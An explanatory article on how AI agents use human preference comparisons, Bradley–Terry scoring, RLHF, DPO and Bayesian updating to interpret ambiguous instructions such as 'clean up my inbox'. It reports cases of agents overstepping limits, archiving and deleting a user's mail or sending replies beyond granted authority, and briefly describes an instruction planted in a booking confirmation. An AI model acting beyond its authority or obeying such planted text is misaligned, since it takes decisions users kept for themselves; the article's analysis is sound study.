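# How AI agents use human preference comparisons to interpret ambiguous instructions

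## What is an ambiguous instruction, and what can a human comparison tell an agent?

An AI agent is a software system, now usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as opening files, sending messages, running programs and spending money. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. The person it acts for is its principal, a term from the law of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American law, defines a principal as someone who agrees that another person will act for them and under their control. AI companies have adopted the term. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, uses it for everyone whose instructions the model should give weight to: Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model,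 and the users. In the simplest case, the only principal is the person who typed the request.

A conventional program receives commands that each have one meaning. An agent's instruction is a request in ordinary language that gives it a goal, and the agent decides for itself which tools to use, in what order, with what inputs, and when to stop. According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), each of these choices is a decision about authority that the user never sees. An instruction is ambiguous if it fits two or more goals that call for different actions, whether because it has two meanings or because it leaves out a needed detail. An agent given such an instruction can pursue the wrong goal and go badly wrong even when every part of it works as designed.

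One remedy is to show people two answers, outcomes or courses of action, ask which is better, and infer what they want from their choices. Each judgement is called a comparison. Developers have used comparisons for years to train language models, and an agent can also ask for one during a task.

### One request, three jobs

Suppose a principal writes, "Clean up my inbox." This instruction has at least three reasonable readings, and each requires the agent to do something different with the mail. The last column of the table follows Gmail's rules, as explained in Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages* and in *Decide Whether to Delete or Archive in Google Mail*, a Brown University help page by Obodda (2026).

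| Reading | What the agent does | If the principal meant something else |
|---|---|---|
| Archive promotions | Takes advertising mail out of the inbox and keeps it in the account | The messages still turn up in searches, and the principal can move them back |
| Delete mail over a year old | Sends every old message to the trash | The principal can restore messages for 30 days; after that nobody can |
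| Sort mail by sender | Puts a label on each sender's messages and removes nothing | The principal takes the labels off |

Thirty days may be too short to notice a deletion, because people rarely open year-old mail. Somebody who needs a receipt for a tax return in April may learn only then that the agent deleted it in January. If the agent also empties the trash, which it might do to be thorough, the user won't have even thirty days to recover the mail.

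OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, lists a case like this among the risks of misaligned goals. A user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional messages from the last six months. OpenAI's preferred reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. The user had explicitly asked for deletion, so the caution has less to do with what the request meant than with the chance that the assistant misjudges which messages are promotions. A user who really did want them deleted might find the question tiresome.

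Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the agent's context as well as the wording. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats a request as underspecified when the two together don't settle a single course of action. For example, "clean up my inbox" has three plausible readings when it comes from a stranger, but only one if the principal wrote yesterday, "I never delete anything, I just want the shop newsletters out of my sight."

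An ambiguous instruction can lack several kinds of information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents, divides a complete instruction into a goal (the intended final result), a context (the inputs, accounts and sources the work needs) and constraints (the permitted actions and the approvals they require). Each task has versions in which one of these is vague or absent. *GIST-CMTF* (2026), which describes a method for narrowing the tools an agent can use at each step, has separate clarifying questions for the goal, the item meant and the permission. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) uses tasks from running computer systems, with instructions that vary in how clear the intent is, how clearly they identify the target, and how much an action could affect. The categories do not match exactly, but all three schemes separate what the person wants from some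 question about how far the agent may go.

Gaps in context are often easy for an agent to fill. It can look up which of two accounts receives the newsletters, for example, but it has no comparable place to look up what the principal wants done with them.

### What the principal wants and what the agent may do

The instruction "Clean up my inbox" is ambiguous about both the goal, which is the outcome the principal wants, and the agent's authority, which is what the principal has allowed it to do. Either can be clear without the other. "Clean up my inbox, but delete nothing" rules out the most dangerous action, but the agent must still choose between archiving and sorting. "I want fewer than fifty messages in there by tonight" specifies the outcome but leaves open whether the remaining messages should go to the archive or the trash.

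*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a story in which Emily asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a good list, but it also archives several threads and deletes some mail. Emily checks and finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted messages were advertisements, so she has lost nothing she cared about. The agent served her goal but made decisions she had kept for herself. Zhang and colleagues call any action beyond the granted authority an out-of-authorisation action, whether or not it does harm. They add that being able to delete files does not give an agent permission to delete them. Emily's agent needed access to her mailbox to read it, and the same access may well have let it delete messages.

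An action can serve the principal's goal and still exceed the agent's authority. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to summarise email but starts writing and sending replies. The principal presumably wants those messages answered at some point.

The law has long defined how far a human agent may go beyond a literal instruction. Under the rules compiled by the American Law Institute, an agent has a duty to act only within the authority the principal has actually given. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), a teaching text, explains that this authority includes whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand them. For example, a driver told to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account, but not a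 games console.

Uncertainty about the principal's goal is distinct from uncertainty about the agent's authority, but the two are related. Deletion is plausibly part of the job if the goal is to free up storage, but not if the goal is to find things faster. An agent that learns more about the goal therefore learns something about its authority, which is the best reason to hope that a learned sense of what people want could partly substitute for permissions.

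Writers on AI agents tend to allow less of this inference than the law does. OpenAI accepts that an assistant must fill in missing details, because a person who had to confirm every step would soon approve everything without reading it. But it wants the assistant and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals, costs and side effects are acceptable, and it wants the assistant to ask before going beyond that scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. *MobileGrail* (2026), a work on safety checks for agents that operate phones, sets the rule that an agent may use information it finds along the way to complete the task but not to enlarge it. An agent adding an event to a calendar may take the address from a booking confirmation. If the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, the agent may not obey it, because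 the user never authorised that disclosure. Under this rule, even "do what Ella tells you" does not authorise a transfer of money to Ella's account.

A principal or developer can also set limits in advance, either in words or with software that blocks the action. An agent can use comparisons to learn what to do in the many cases those limits don't cover.

### Why people compare instead of specifying

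The principal could instead write down exactly what "clean" means, but for an inbox this is surprisingly laborious. A shop that sends promotions also sends receipts, and an airline may put a boarding pass and a credit-card offer in one message. The principal may want to keep newsletters from friends, anything with a star, and perhaps unread messages, but not those unread since 2023. Most people have never formulated these rules and could not list them on request, but they can usually pick which of two versions of their own inbox they prefer.

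*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for goals that people recognise when they see them but struggle to define, such as having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula is likely to reward behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. Demonstrating the task does not always help either, because a human cannot easily demonstrate movements for a machine with many joints and a very different body. Choosing between two short video clips requires neither programming nor skill at the task. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training language models makes the same point about text, that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves.

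Comparisons also don't require people to choose a number. Someone who rates a tidied inbox four out of five has to decide what a four means, and someone else may decide differently. Lambert reports that almost all practitioners train on pairwise choices and treat ratings as secondary.

Comparisons are convenient, but each one carries little information, and that information depends on what the person was shown. A picture of the inbox looks the same whether the agent has archived the promotions or deleted them. To learn which the principal prefers, the agent has to show the courses of action or say where the messages went. A choice between two options is also only relative. A principal who prefers deleting the promotions to deleting all the old mail may still be appalled by both. Christiano and colleagues let people answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them,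 and left the pairs people could not compare out of the data. Neither answer means "you should not have done either of these". That gap is tolerable for a question about goals, since the agent can offer better options next time. It matters more for a question about authority, where the principal often needs to be able to answer "neither".

The idea has a long history outside computing. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it through philosophers and economists who hoped to measure human wants on a single scale, and then to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 published the model that most training on comparisons still uses to turn choices into scores. By about 2011, researchers were using human ratings and rankings in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Christiano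 and colleagues then scaled the approach up to large neural networks, testing it on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to language models, most visibly in its InstructGPT models of 2022, and the method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert describes it as a combination of economics, philosophy and control theory.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. When a task has a checkable result, such as a mathematical answer or a program that must pass its tests, developers can train on the result directly. They use preferences when no correct answer exists. Tidying the inbox falls somewhere between these cases, because there is no answer key to check it against, but there is a right answer that only the principal can supply.

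### Comparisons in training and comparisons during a task

During training, developers use comparisons to shape a general model before any particular request arrives. Many people, often paid contractors, look at pairs of answers or action sequences and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores behaviour as those people would. They then adjust the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that its behaviour earns higher scores. The score is a preference signal, a general term for whatever is learned from comparisons, whether by the agent or during its training. If the people who compared inbox-tidying runs mostly disliked those that deleted mail, the finished agent will tend to archive mail for every user.

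During a task, the comparisons come from one person and concern one request. Before acting, the agent might show the principal two plans, such as archiving 400 promotions or moving 2,000 old messages to the trash, and ask which is closer to what they had in mind. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) explains that the agent should ask at that point because a premature action may be irreversible. The agent could also ask a question that isn't a comparison, such as "Do you want anything deleted?" Either way, the answer determines what the agent does with this inbox and need not change the model.

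Where someone makes a comparison does not determine how it is used. In the middle of a task, ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers side by side and asks for a choice. Lambert presents these choices as a source of preference data, which is used to train later models.

An agent needs both uses. If it knew nothing about people in general, it would have to ask about every message. OpenAI wants its models to assume that a user's goals resemble those of an average, reasonable person, so that they don't ask trivial questions. Askell and colleagues want requests interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally", and want the agent to ask the principal when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Training can teach an agent what an average person probably means, but not that this principal is a lawyer who must keep every message for seven years.

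The principal also has the authority to permit actions in the mailbox, which a contractor lacks. A contractor who prefers the run in which the agent deleted old mail is only giving an opinion about somebody else's mailbox. When the principal chooses the plan that deletes 2,000 messages, knowing that the agent is about to carry it out, the choice comes close to giving permission, though asking for permission outright would be safer.

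## How do comparisons become an estimate of the goal?

When a principal picks one tidied inbox over another, the agent learns only which one she prefers. To infer that she wants the advertising out of sight, it needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they want. Most work on language models uses the Bradley–Terry model for this. Developers use it to train a reward model or to train the agent's policy directly. An agent can also use it during a task to weigh the goals its principal might have.

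### The Bradley–Terry model

Let r(A) be a number that measures how good option A is in the eyes of the person choosing, and r(B) the same for option B. These numbers are the scores. Under the model, the person picks A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, which turns the gap between the two scores into odds. At a gap of 2, the odds in favour of A are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the rest of the formula converts those odds into a probability of 0.88. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. A negative gap gives 1 minus the probability for the matching positive gap, so a gap of −2 gives 0.12. Someone who chooses this way sometimes picks the worse option, mostly when the two are nearly equal.

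Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A gap of 1 in score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the analogy is limited because the randomness in sport comes from the game, with each player's ability fixed, while in RLHF it comes from the person choosing. The justification for predicting choices from scores in RLHF is a rule from the psychology of choice, due to Luce and Shepard, that people pick an option with a probability proportional to its utility.

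The formula assumes that a single number for each option can capture a person's preferences, so it cannot represent someone who usually prefers archiving to deleting, deleting to sorting, and sorting to archiving. It also assumes that how often people choose the lower-scored option depends only on the gap between the two scores, and not on who they are or how tired they are.

### Fitting a reward model

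In practice nobody knows the scores, so developers run the formula backwards and look for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, it scores the answer the person chose, w, and the answer the person rejected, l, and the training procedure computes

loss = −log P(w preferred to l)

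If the reward model gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.88, the loss is 0.13. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.13 at 0.12, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all the pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that when the score is a weighted sum of features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

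Suppose 1,000 contractors compare an inbox run that archives promotions with one that deletes old mail, and 880 prefer archiving. The best-fitting gap is then almost exactly 2. If all 1,000 preferred archiving, a larger gap would always lower the loss, so the gap would keep growing unless something else in training limited it. The estimated strength of a preference therefore depends on how often people disagree or waver.

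Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the policy for higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(y) − β × (drift from the starting model)

where y stands for the policy's answers and β sets the price of drifting. The drift is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become under the new policy, and averages this over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero if training has changed nothing.

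Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to the ones people compared, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the penalty at every token, meaning each word or word fragment the model produces.

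Suppose a starting model archives promotions half the time and deletes old mail the other half, and a reward model scores archiving 2 points higher. With β at 1, the best policy archives 88% of the time. With β at 0.5 it archives 98% of the time, and with β at 4 only 62%. Even a correct reward model therefore leaves some deletion in the policy unless the developers set β very low, which weakens the penalty on drift from the starting model and gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

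### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues made this approach practical for large neural networks in 2017. Their experiments ran three processes at once. A policy acted in a simulated world, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. The policy's next round of training used the rewards this model predicted. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. People judged only whole clips, but the reward model could still learn which moments made a clip better.

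On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the task's real reward. With 1,400 comparisons from artificial judges that always chose the clip with the higher real reward, agents did slightly better than with the real reward itself, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success. For Ant, a four-legged robot, human judgements worked better than artificial ones. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

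Results varied more across seven Atari games, where agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons per game. They learned a good deal in most games, and in some they matched or beat agents trained on the game score. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one that had to discover passing by chance. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

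The team then trained agents on behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Another robot learned to run forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results are weaker evidence about what untrained people can teach.

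Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. People had to keep making comparisons throughout training because a reward model fitted only to early clips captured only part of the goal. The following year, some of the same researchers combined comparisons with demonstrations in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Their method beat plain imitation on seven of nine games and exceeded human performance on two without using the game score.

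### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning on a reward model is slow and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found that, for the objective above, the reward model drops out of the algebra. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained policy gives answer y to a request, and π₀(y) for the starting model's probability. The policy that best trades score against drift is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

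This policy takes each answer's original probability and boosts it according to the answer's score. Z is the sum of all the boosted values, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Estimating Z takes a lot of compute because the sum runs over every text the model could write.

Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

So if the policy is the best one for some set of scores, its own probabilities reveal those scores, apart from the term with Z. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores, and Z is the same for both answers to a request. Subtracting one score from the other removes it:

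r(w) − r(l) = β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l))

Developers can put this gap into the loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons. This procedure, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the starting model and the rejected one less likely. It makes the largest corrections where the policy ranks a pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

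"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters, which is small today. When DPO was used to summarise Reddit posts, its summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for the usual reinforcement-learning method at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to that method's in 58% of comparisons.

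DPO makes the same assumption about human choice as a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that any set of preferences a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent can also be expressed using the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the starting model's. DPO is a simpler way to reach the same estimate, so it cannot extract anything from the comparisons that the Bradley–Terry formula leaves out.

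### Updating beliefs about one principal's goal

A trained policy reflects many people's choices. To work out what one principal wants done with their inbox, the agent can instead list possible goals, give each a probability, and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule after each answer. It multiplies each goal's earlier probability by the chance that the principal would make the observed choice if that goal were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

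In an example with invented numbers, the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the principal wants promotions archived, 0.3 that she wants old mail deleted, and 0.2 that she wants her mail sorted and nothing removed. It shows her two versions of her inbox, X with the promotions archived and Y with the old mail deleted. X scores 2 points more than Y if she wants promotions archived, and 2 points less if she wants old mail deleted. If she only wants sorting, neither is right, but X scores 1 point more because it does less damage. She picks X.

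| Goal | Before | Score of X minus score of Y | Chance of picking X | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive promotions | 0.50 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.440 | 0.71 |
| Delete old mail | 0.30 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.036 | 0.06 |
| Sort only | 0.20 | +1 | 0.73 | 0.146 | 0.23 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.622, gives the last column. The agent now gives deletion a low but nonzero probability, since people sometimes click the wrong picture. If it assumed people never made mistakes, it would have ruled out deletion permanently.

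The probability of sorting has risen from 0.20 to 0.23, although a principal who wants only sorting would dislike both inboxes. The comparison gave her no way to say so, and her choice of the less bad inbox is only weak evidence for sorting but strong evidence for archiving. A different pair of inboxes would distinguish the two goals. Suppose inbox Z has labels on every message and nothing moved. X beats Z by 2 points if the goal is archiving and by 0.5 if it is deletion, but loses by 2 if it is sorting. If she picks X again, the probabilities become 0.91 for archiving, 0.05 for deletion and 0.04 for sorting. Repeating the original question would not help in the same way, because a person who misread the pictures once may misread them again.

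Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of updating on a task where a computer can do it exactly. They simulated 624 travellers, each with different preferences about a flight's departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the traveller had chosen. An assistant that applied Bayes' rule to all 624 possible travellers predicted new choices correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from 2024, scored 37% after one round and no higher after five. Larger models from 2024 and 2025 did better but stayed well below 81%.

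Training raised Gemma's score to 76% when it learned to imitate the Bayesian assistant, including its early wrong guesses, but only to 61% when it learned from the correct answers alone. Imitation apparently taught the model how much to conclude from little evidence, which the correct answers don't show. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the same models' internal representations. The model trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses matched the ideal recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers, and its middle layers encoded probabilities close to those given by Bayes' rule. When the researchers altered these probabilities, the recommendations partly changed to match.

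These results come from small models on a simple, well-defined problem, so they are weak evidence of how well a leading model of late 2026 would do. An agent that can run code also doesn't need to update intuitively, because it can do the arithmetic in the table with a few lines of code. The list of goals and the score gaps are harder to compute, and both were invented for the inbox example.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

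More data corrects some errors in an estimate but not all. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited comparisons from it would be enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even when the data are unlimited.

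Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions about what people will choose, because these depend only on the gaps between scores. If the archived inbox scores 3 and the deleted one scores 1, the gap is 2, just as it is if they score −97 and −99. When people compare only answers to the same request, a different constant can be added for each request, so a score of 3 on an inbox task can't be compared with a score of 3 on a travel booking. This is harmless for training, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that scores differing only by these constants lead to the same best policy. The InstructGPT team chose a constant that made the average score of human-written demonstrations zero.

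The constant matters once somebody compares a single score with a threshold, for example by letting an agent act whenever the score exceeds 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single score is not the probability that an answer is right, and that using it to decide what is safe requires a separate calibration step. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes adding an outside option when the comparisons are collected, so that people can reject every answer offered. The score then measures the odds of choosing an answer over the outside option, and an answer that scores below zero is unacceptable. For an inbox, the natural outside option is to leave the mail alone. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar theoretical result, that the constant disappears if people also compare pieces of behaviour with an empty piece in which nothing happens.

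Comparisons don't show how the principal values features on which the options never differed. Neither X nor Y touched her starred messages, so her choice is compatible with any view about them. Liu, Shi and Sun say that, for weighted features, comparisons identify only the weights that change the difference between scores. A reward model will still score a run that deletes starred mail, but that score is generalised from other cases.

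Some differences are also invisible to the person comparing. A picture of the inbox, for example, doesn't show whether promotions were archived or deleted. The standard versions of the robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalise large torques, the turning forces in the robot's joints. Torque doesn't show in a video clip, so the team removed the penalty. That was reasonable for simulated robots, but it means their method could not have taught an agent to avoid straining its motors.

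Comparisons leave more of the goal undetermined when the agent works somewhere new. In the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, comparisons do not constrain the reward for events that could not happen where people made the comparisons. If every mailbox in the training data kept deleted messages for 30 days, permanent deletion never happened there. An agent that later works on a mail server with no trash folder can estimate the reward for permanent deletion only by generalising from other events.

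Comparisons show which option a person prefers, but they may not show how strongly. Suppose two people always choose archiving emails over deleting them. One mildly prefers it, while the other would lose her tax records if her emails were deleted. If neither ever makes a mistake, their answers are identical. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of a person's preferences, while comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors also reveal their relative strength. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and the inference depends on their mistakes following its formula exactly. It also takes many answers for a pattern of errors to show. If a person answers only three questions about her inbox, the agent can learn that she prefers archiving long before it learns that deletion would be a disaster.

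An agent can become confident in the wrong goal when the right one is missing from its list. Suppose the principal wants the promotions permanently deleted and everything else left alone, which is not one of the three listed goals. She prefers X to Y because Y destroyed old letters, and X to Z because Z left the advertising in place. The agent ends up 91% sure that she wants promotions archived, and more questions of this kind would make it surer. Because the probabilities must add up to 1 across the listed goals, evidence for a missing goal raises the probability of the listed goal closest to it.

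*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes the same failure in a robot arm that learns when people push it. A woman pushes the arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her, but none of the goals the robot can learn involve distance from people. The robot attributes the push to one of the goals on its list and changes its behaviour in a way she did not intend. Tracking uncertainty does not help, because the robot estimates which listed goal is right and assumes that one of them is. The paper proposes learning less from corrections that no listed goal explains well, which reduced unintended learning in a study with people and a real arm. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the check to demonstrations. The check would not have caught the inbox error, however, because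 "archive promotions" explains both of the principal's choices well.

A language model can also add candidate goals to the list. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, built an agent that writes its candidate goals in plain words and adds, revises and drops them during the conversation. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for twelve, and mention only later that it must contain no dairy. A designer is unlikely to have listed that combination beforehand. One version of the system has a language model compare sets of goals two at a time for how well they fit the conversation, then ranks them by wins and losses. These comparisons add no new evidence about what the shopper wants, because they come from the model rather than from her. In tests on shopping, household robots and programming,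 the system matched users' intentions better than agents without an explicit list, though most of the users were simulated. It still depends on the principal or the model proposing the right goal.

### Preferring an outcome and permitting the agent to produce it

Because of the free constant, an agent cannot learn how much its principal minds it acting without her authority, however many comparisons between finished inboxes it sees. Suppose she dislikes having her mail rearranged without being asked, and that this lowers the score of every rearrangement by c points. X then scores r(X) − c and Y scores r(Y) − c, so the gap between them is still r(X) − r(Y). Her choice of X therefore moves the agent's beliefs to 0.71, 0.06 and 0.23 whether c is zero or a thousand.

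Adding "leave my mail alone" to the options is of limited help, because if she picks it over X, the agent cannot tell whether she dislikes archiving or dislikes not being asked. A better pair, such as "archive the promotions now" and "show me the list, then archive them", keeps the outcome fixed and varies the procedure. The gap is then c minus the nuisance of looking at a list, and her answer is direct evidence of whether she wants to be asked. Developers who want to learn this from preference data would have to collect such comparisons deliberately, because comparisons of results never include that information.

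Even a good estimate of c only predicts how Emily would feel, and doesn't give her agent permission to act. The agent exceeded its authority even though it deleted nothing she cared about. With archiving at 0.71, it has good reason to propose archiving the promotions first. But unless she has already allowed it to move her mail, it must wait for her to agree before archiving them.

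## Which comparison should an agent ask for, and when are words better?

In the inbox example, the agent asked its principal about inboxes X and Y first, then about X and Z. That was the right order, and an agent can work this out before asking anything. Robotics researchers call this active preference learning, because the learner chooses its questions instead of taking whatever comparisons arrive. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) set out a version of it. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gave it the form that later work treats as standard.

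### Measuring a question in bits

The agent keeps a probability for each candidate goal and generates some pairs of outcomes. For each pair, it calculates how much, on average, the person's answer would reduce its uncertainty about the goal. It asks the person to compare the pair with the largest average reduction, updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule, and repeats.

Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty. To measure uncertainty in bits, the agent multiplies each goal's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. An agent has one bit of uncertainty when two goals are equally likely and zero when it is certain of the goal. With probabilities of 0.5 for archiving promotions, 0.3 for deleting old mail and 0.2 for sorting, the agent starts with 1.49 bits. That would fall to 1.08 if the principal picked X and to 1.18 if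 she picked Y. The agent expects her to pick X with probability 0.62, so the average after her answer is 1.12 bits and the gain is about 0.37.

Bıyık and colleagues rearrange the same quantity in a more revealing way:

information gain = (agent's uncertainty about her answer) − (her own uncertainty when answering)

The agent calculates the second term for each candidate goal, as if that goal were the true one, and averages the results. For X and Y, the two terms are 0.96 and 0.59, so the difference is again 0.37. The formula gives higher scores to questions that the person finds easy to answer but whose answers the agent can't predict.

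The agent learns nothing from a pair if every candidate goal gives the same probability of her choosing the first option. If the agent shows her X twice, she is equally likely to pick either copy under every goal, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If it shows her X beside an inbox it has emptied, and every goal gives X a probability of 0.98, she would find the question very easy, but the gain would still be 0.14 − 0.14 = 0.

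The best pair to ask about changes as the answers come in. The table gives the information gain, in bits, for each pair of the three inboxes, using the scores from the earlier example.

| Pair | Before any answer | After she picks X over Y | After she also picks X over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| X or Z | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Y or Z | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The agent should therefore ask about X and Y, then about X and Z. After that, it would learn little from any pair. Even 0.11 is an overestimate, because it assumes that she would consider a repeated question afresh.

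This procedure is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next question without planning the ones after it. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a greedy agent needs at most about 2.3 times as many questions as the best possible sequence to collect 90% of that sequence's information. This holds if the agent chooses from a finite set of questions and calculates the gains exactly.

The stopping rule subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain, and the agent stops when even the best question scores below zero. If the penalty for interrupting the principal is 0.2 bits, the agent asks two questions and stops. The rule is optimal for an agent that maximises information gain minus the penalty, but it requires expressing a person's annoyance in bits, and there is no obvious way to do that.

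The measure also doesn't account for the stakes. A question that distinguishes archiving from sorting can yield as many bits as one that distinguishes archiving from permanent deletion, although only the second could keep the agent from deleting the principal's tax records. And when the agent is certain what she wants, every question about her goal has a gain of zero, even if she has never allowed it to move her mail. The agent can use the rule to decide when to stop asking about preferences, but it needs a separate basis for deciding when to ask for permission.

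### Pairs that people can tell apart

The 2017 method used a different measure, called volume removal, to choose the question whose answer would rule out as many candidate goals as possible. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. To split that range in half, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can answer reliably by watching.

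Bıyık and colleagues traced the problem to the measure itself. Volume removal accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the answer but not the person's, so a question that offers the same option twice gets the highest possible score. The method had worked in practice only because search algorithms usually got stuck on a more useful question before finding this one. In simulations, robots that used information gain learned faster, and people who tried both methods said the information gain questions were easier.

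Information gain still depends on a formula for when people hesitate, but two clips can have quite different scores and look the same to the person watching. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) learns which clips people can tell apart by looking at when they decline to choose. Its system places clips of robot behaviour on a kind of map, and training moves two clips apart if people could say which was better and closer together if they couldn't. When choosing new pairs to ask about, the system favours distances at which people have often given clear answers.

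In a test of CLARIFY, people judged a simulated walking robot over three runs of 100 questions each. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions, compared with 53% for a method that picks the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. Their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the other method, and the robot walked considerably better. But choosing questions for clarity alone can make results worse. When the system chose only the distances with the clearest answers, success at turning a dial in simulation fell from 78% to 61%, probably because the questions became too similar.

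Pictures of an inbox don't show whether promotions were archived or deleted, so people would decline to choose between the two, and a system like CLARIFY, which avoids unclear pairs, would learn to stop asking. In this case the agent should keep the question and describe the difference in words.

### Starting from the instruction

A real agent can get its starting probabilities from the instruction itself. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) does this for a route planner. A user might write, "I prefer routes that are safe and scenic, with a moderate focus on speed". A language model turns the request into weights on ten concepts, such as safety, scenery and battery use. The system queries the model several times and treats the spread of its answers as uncertainty about the weights. It then uses comparisons between routes to update the weights through the Bradley–Terry formula.

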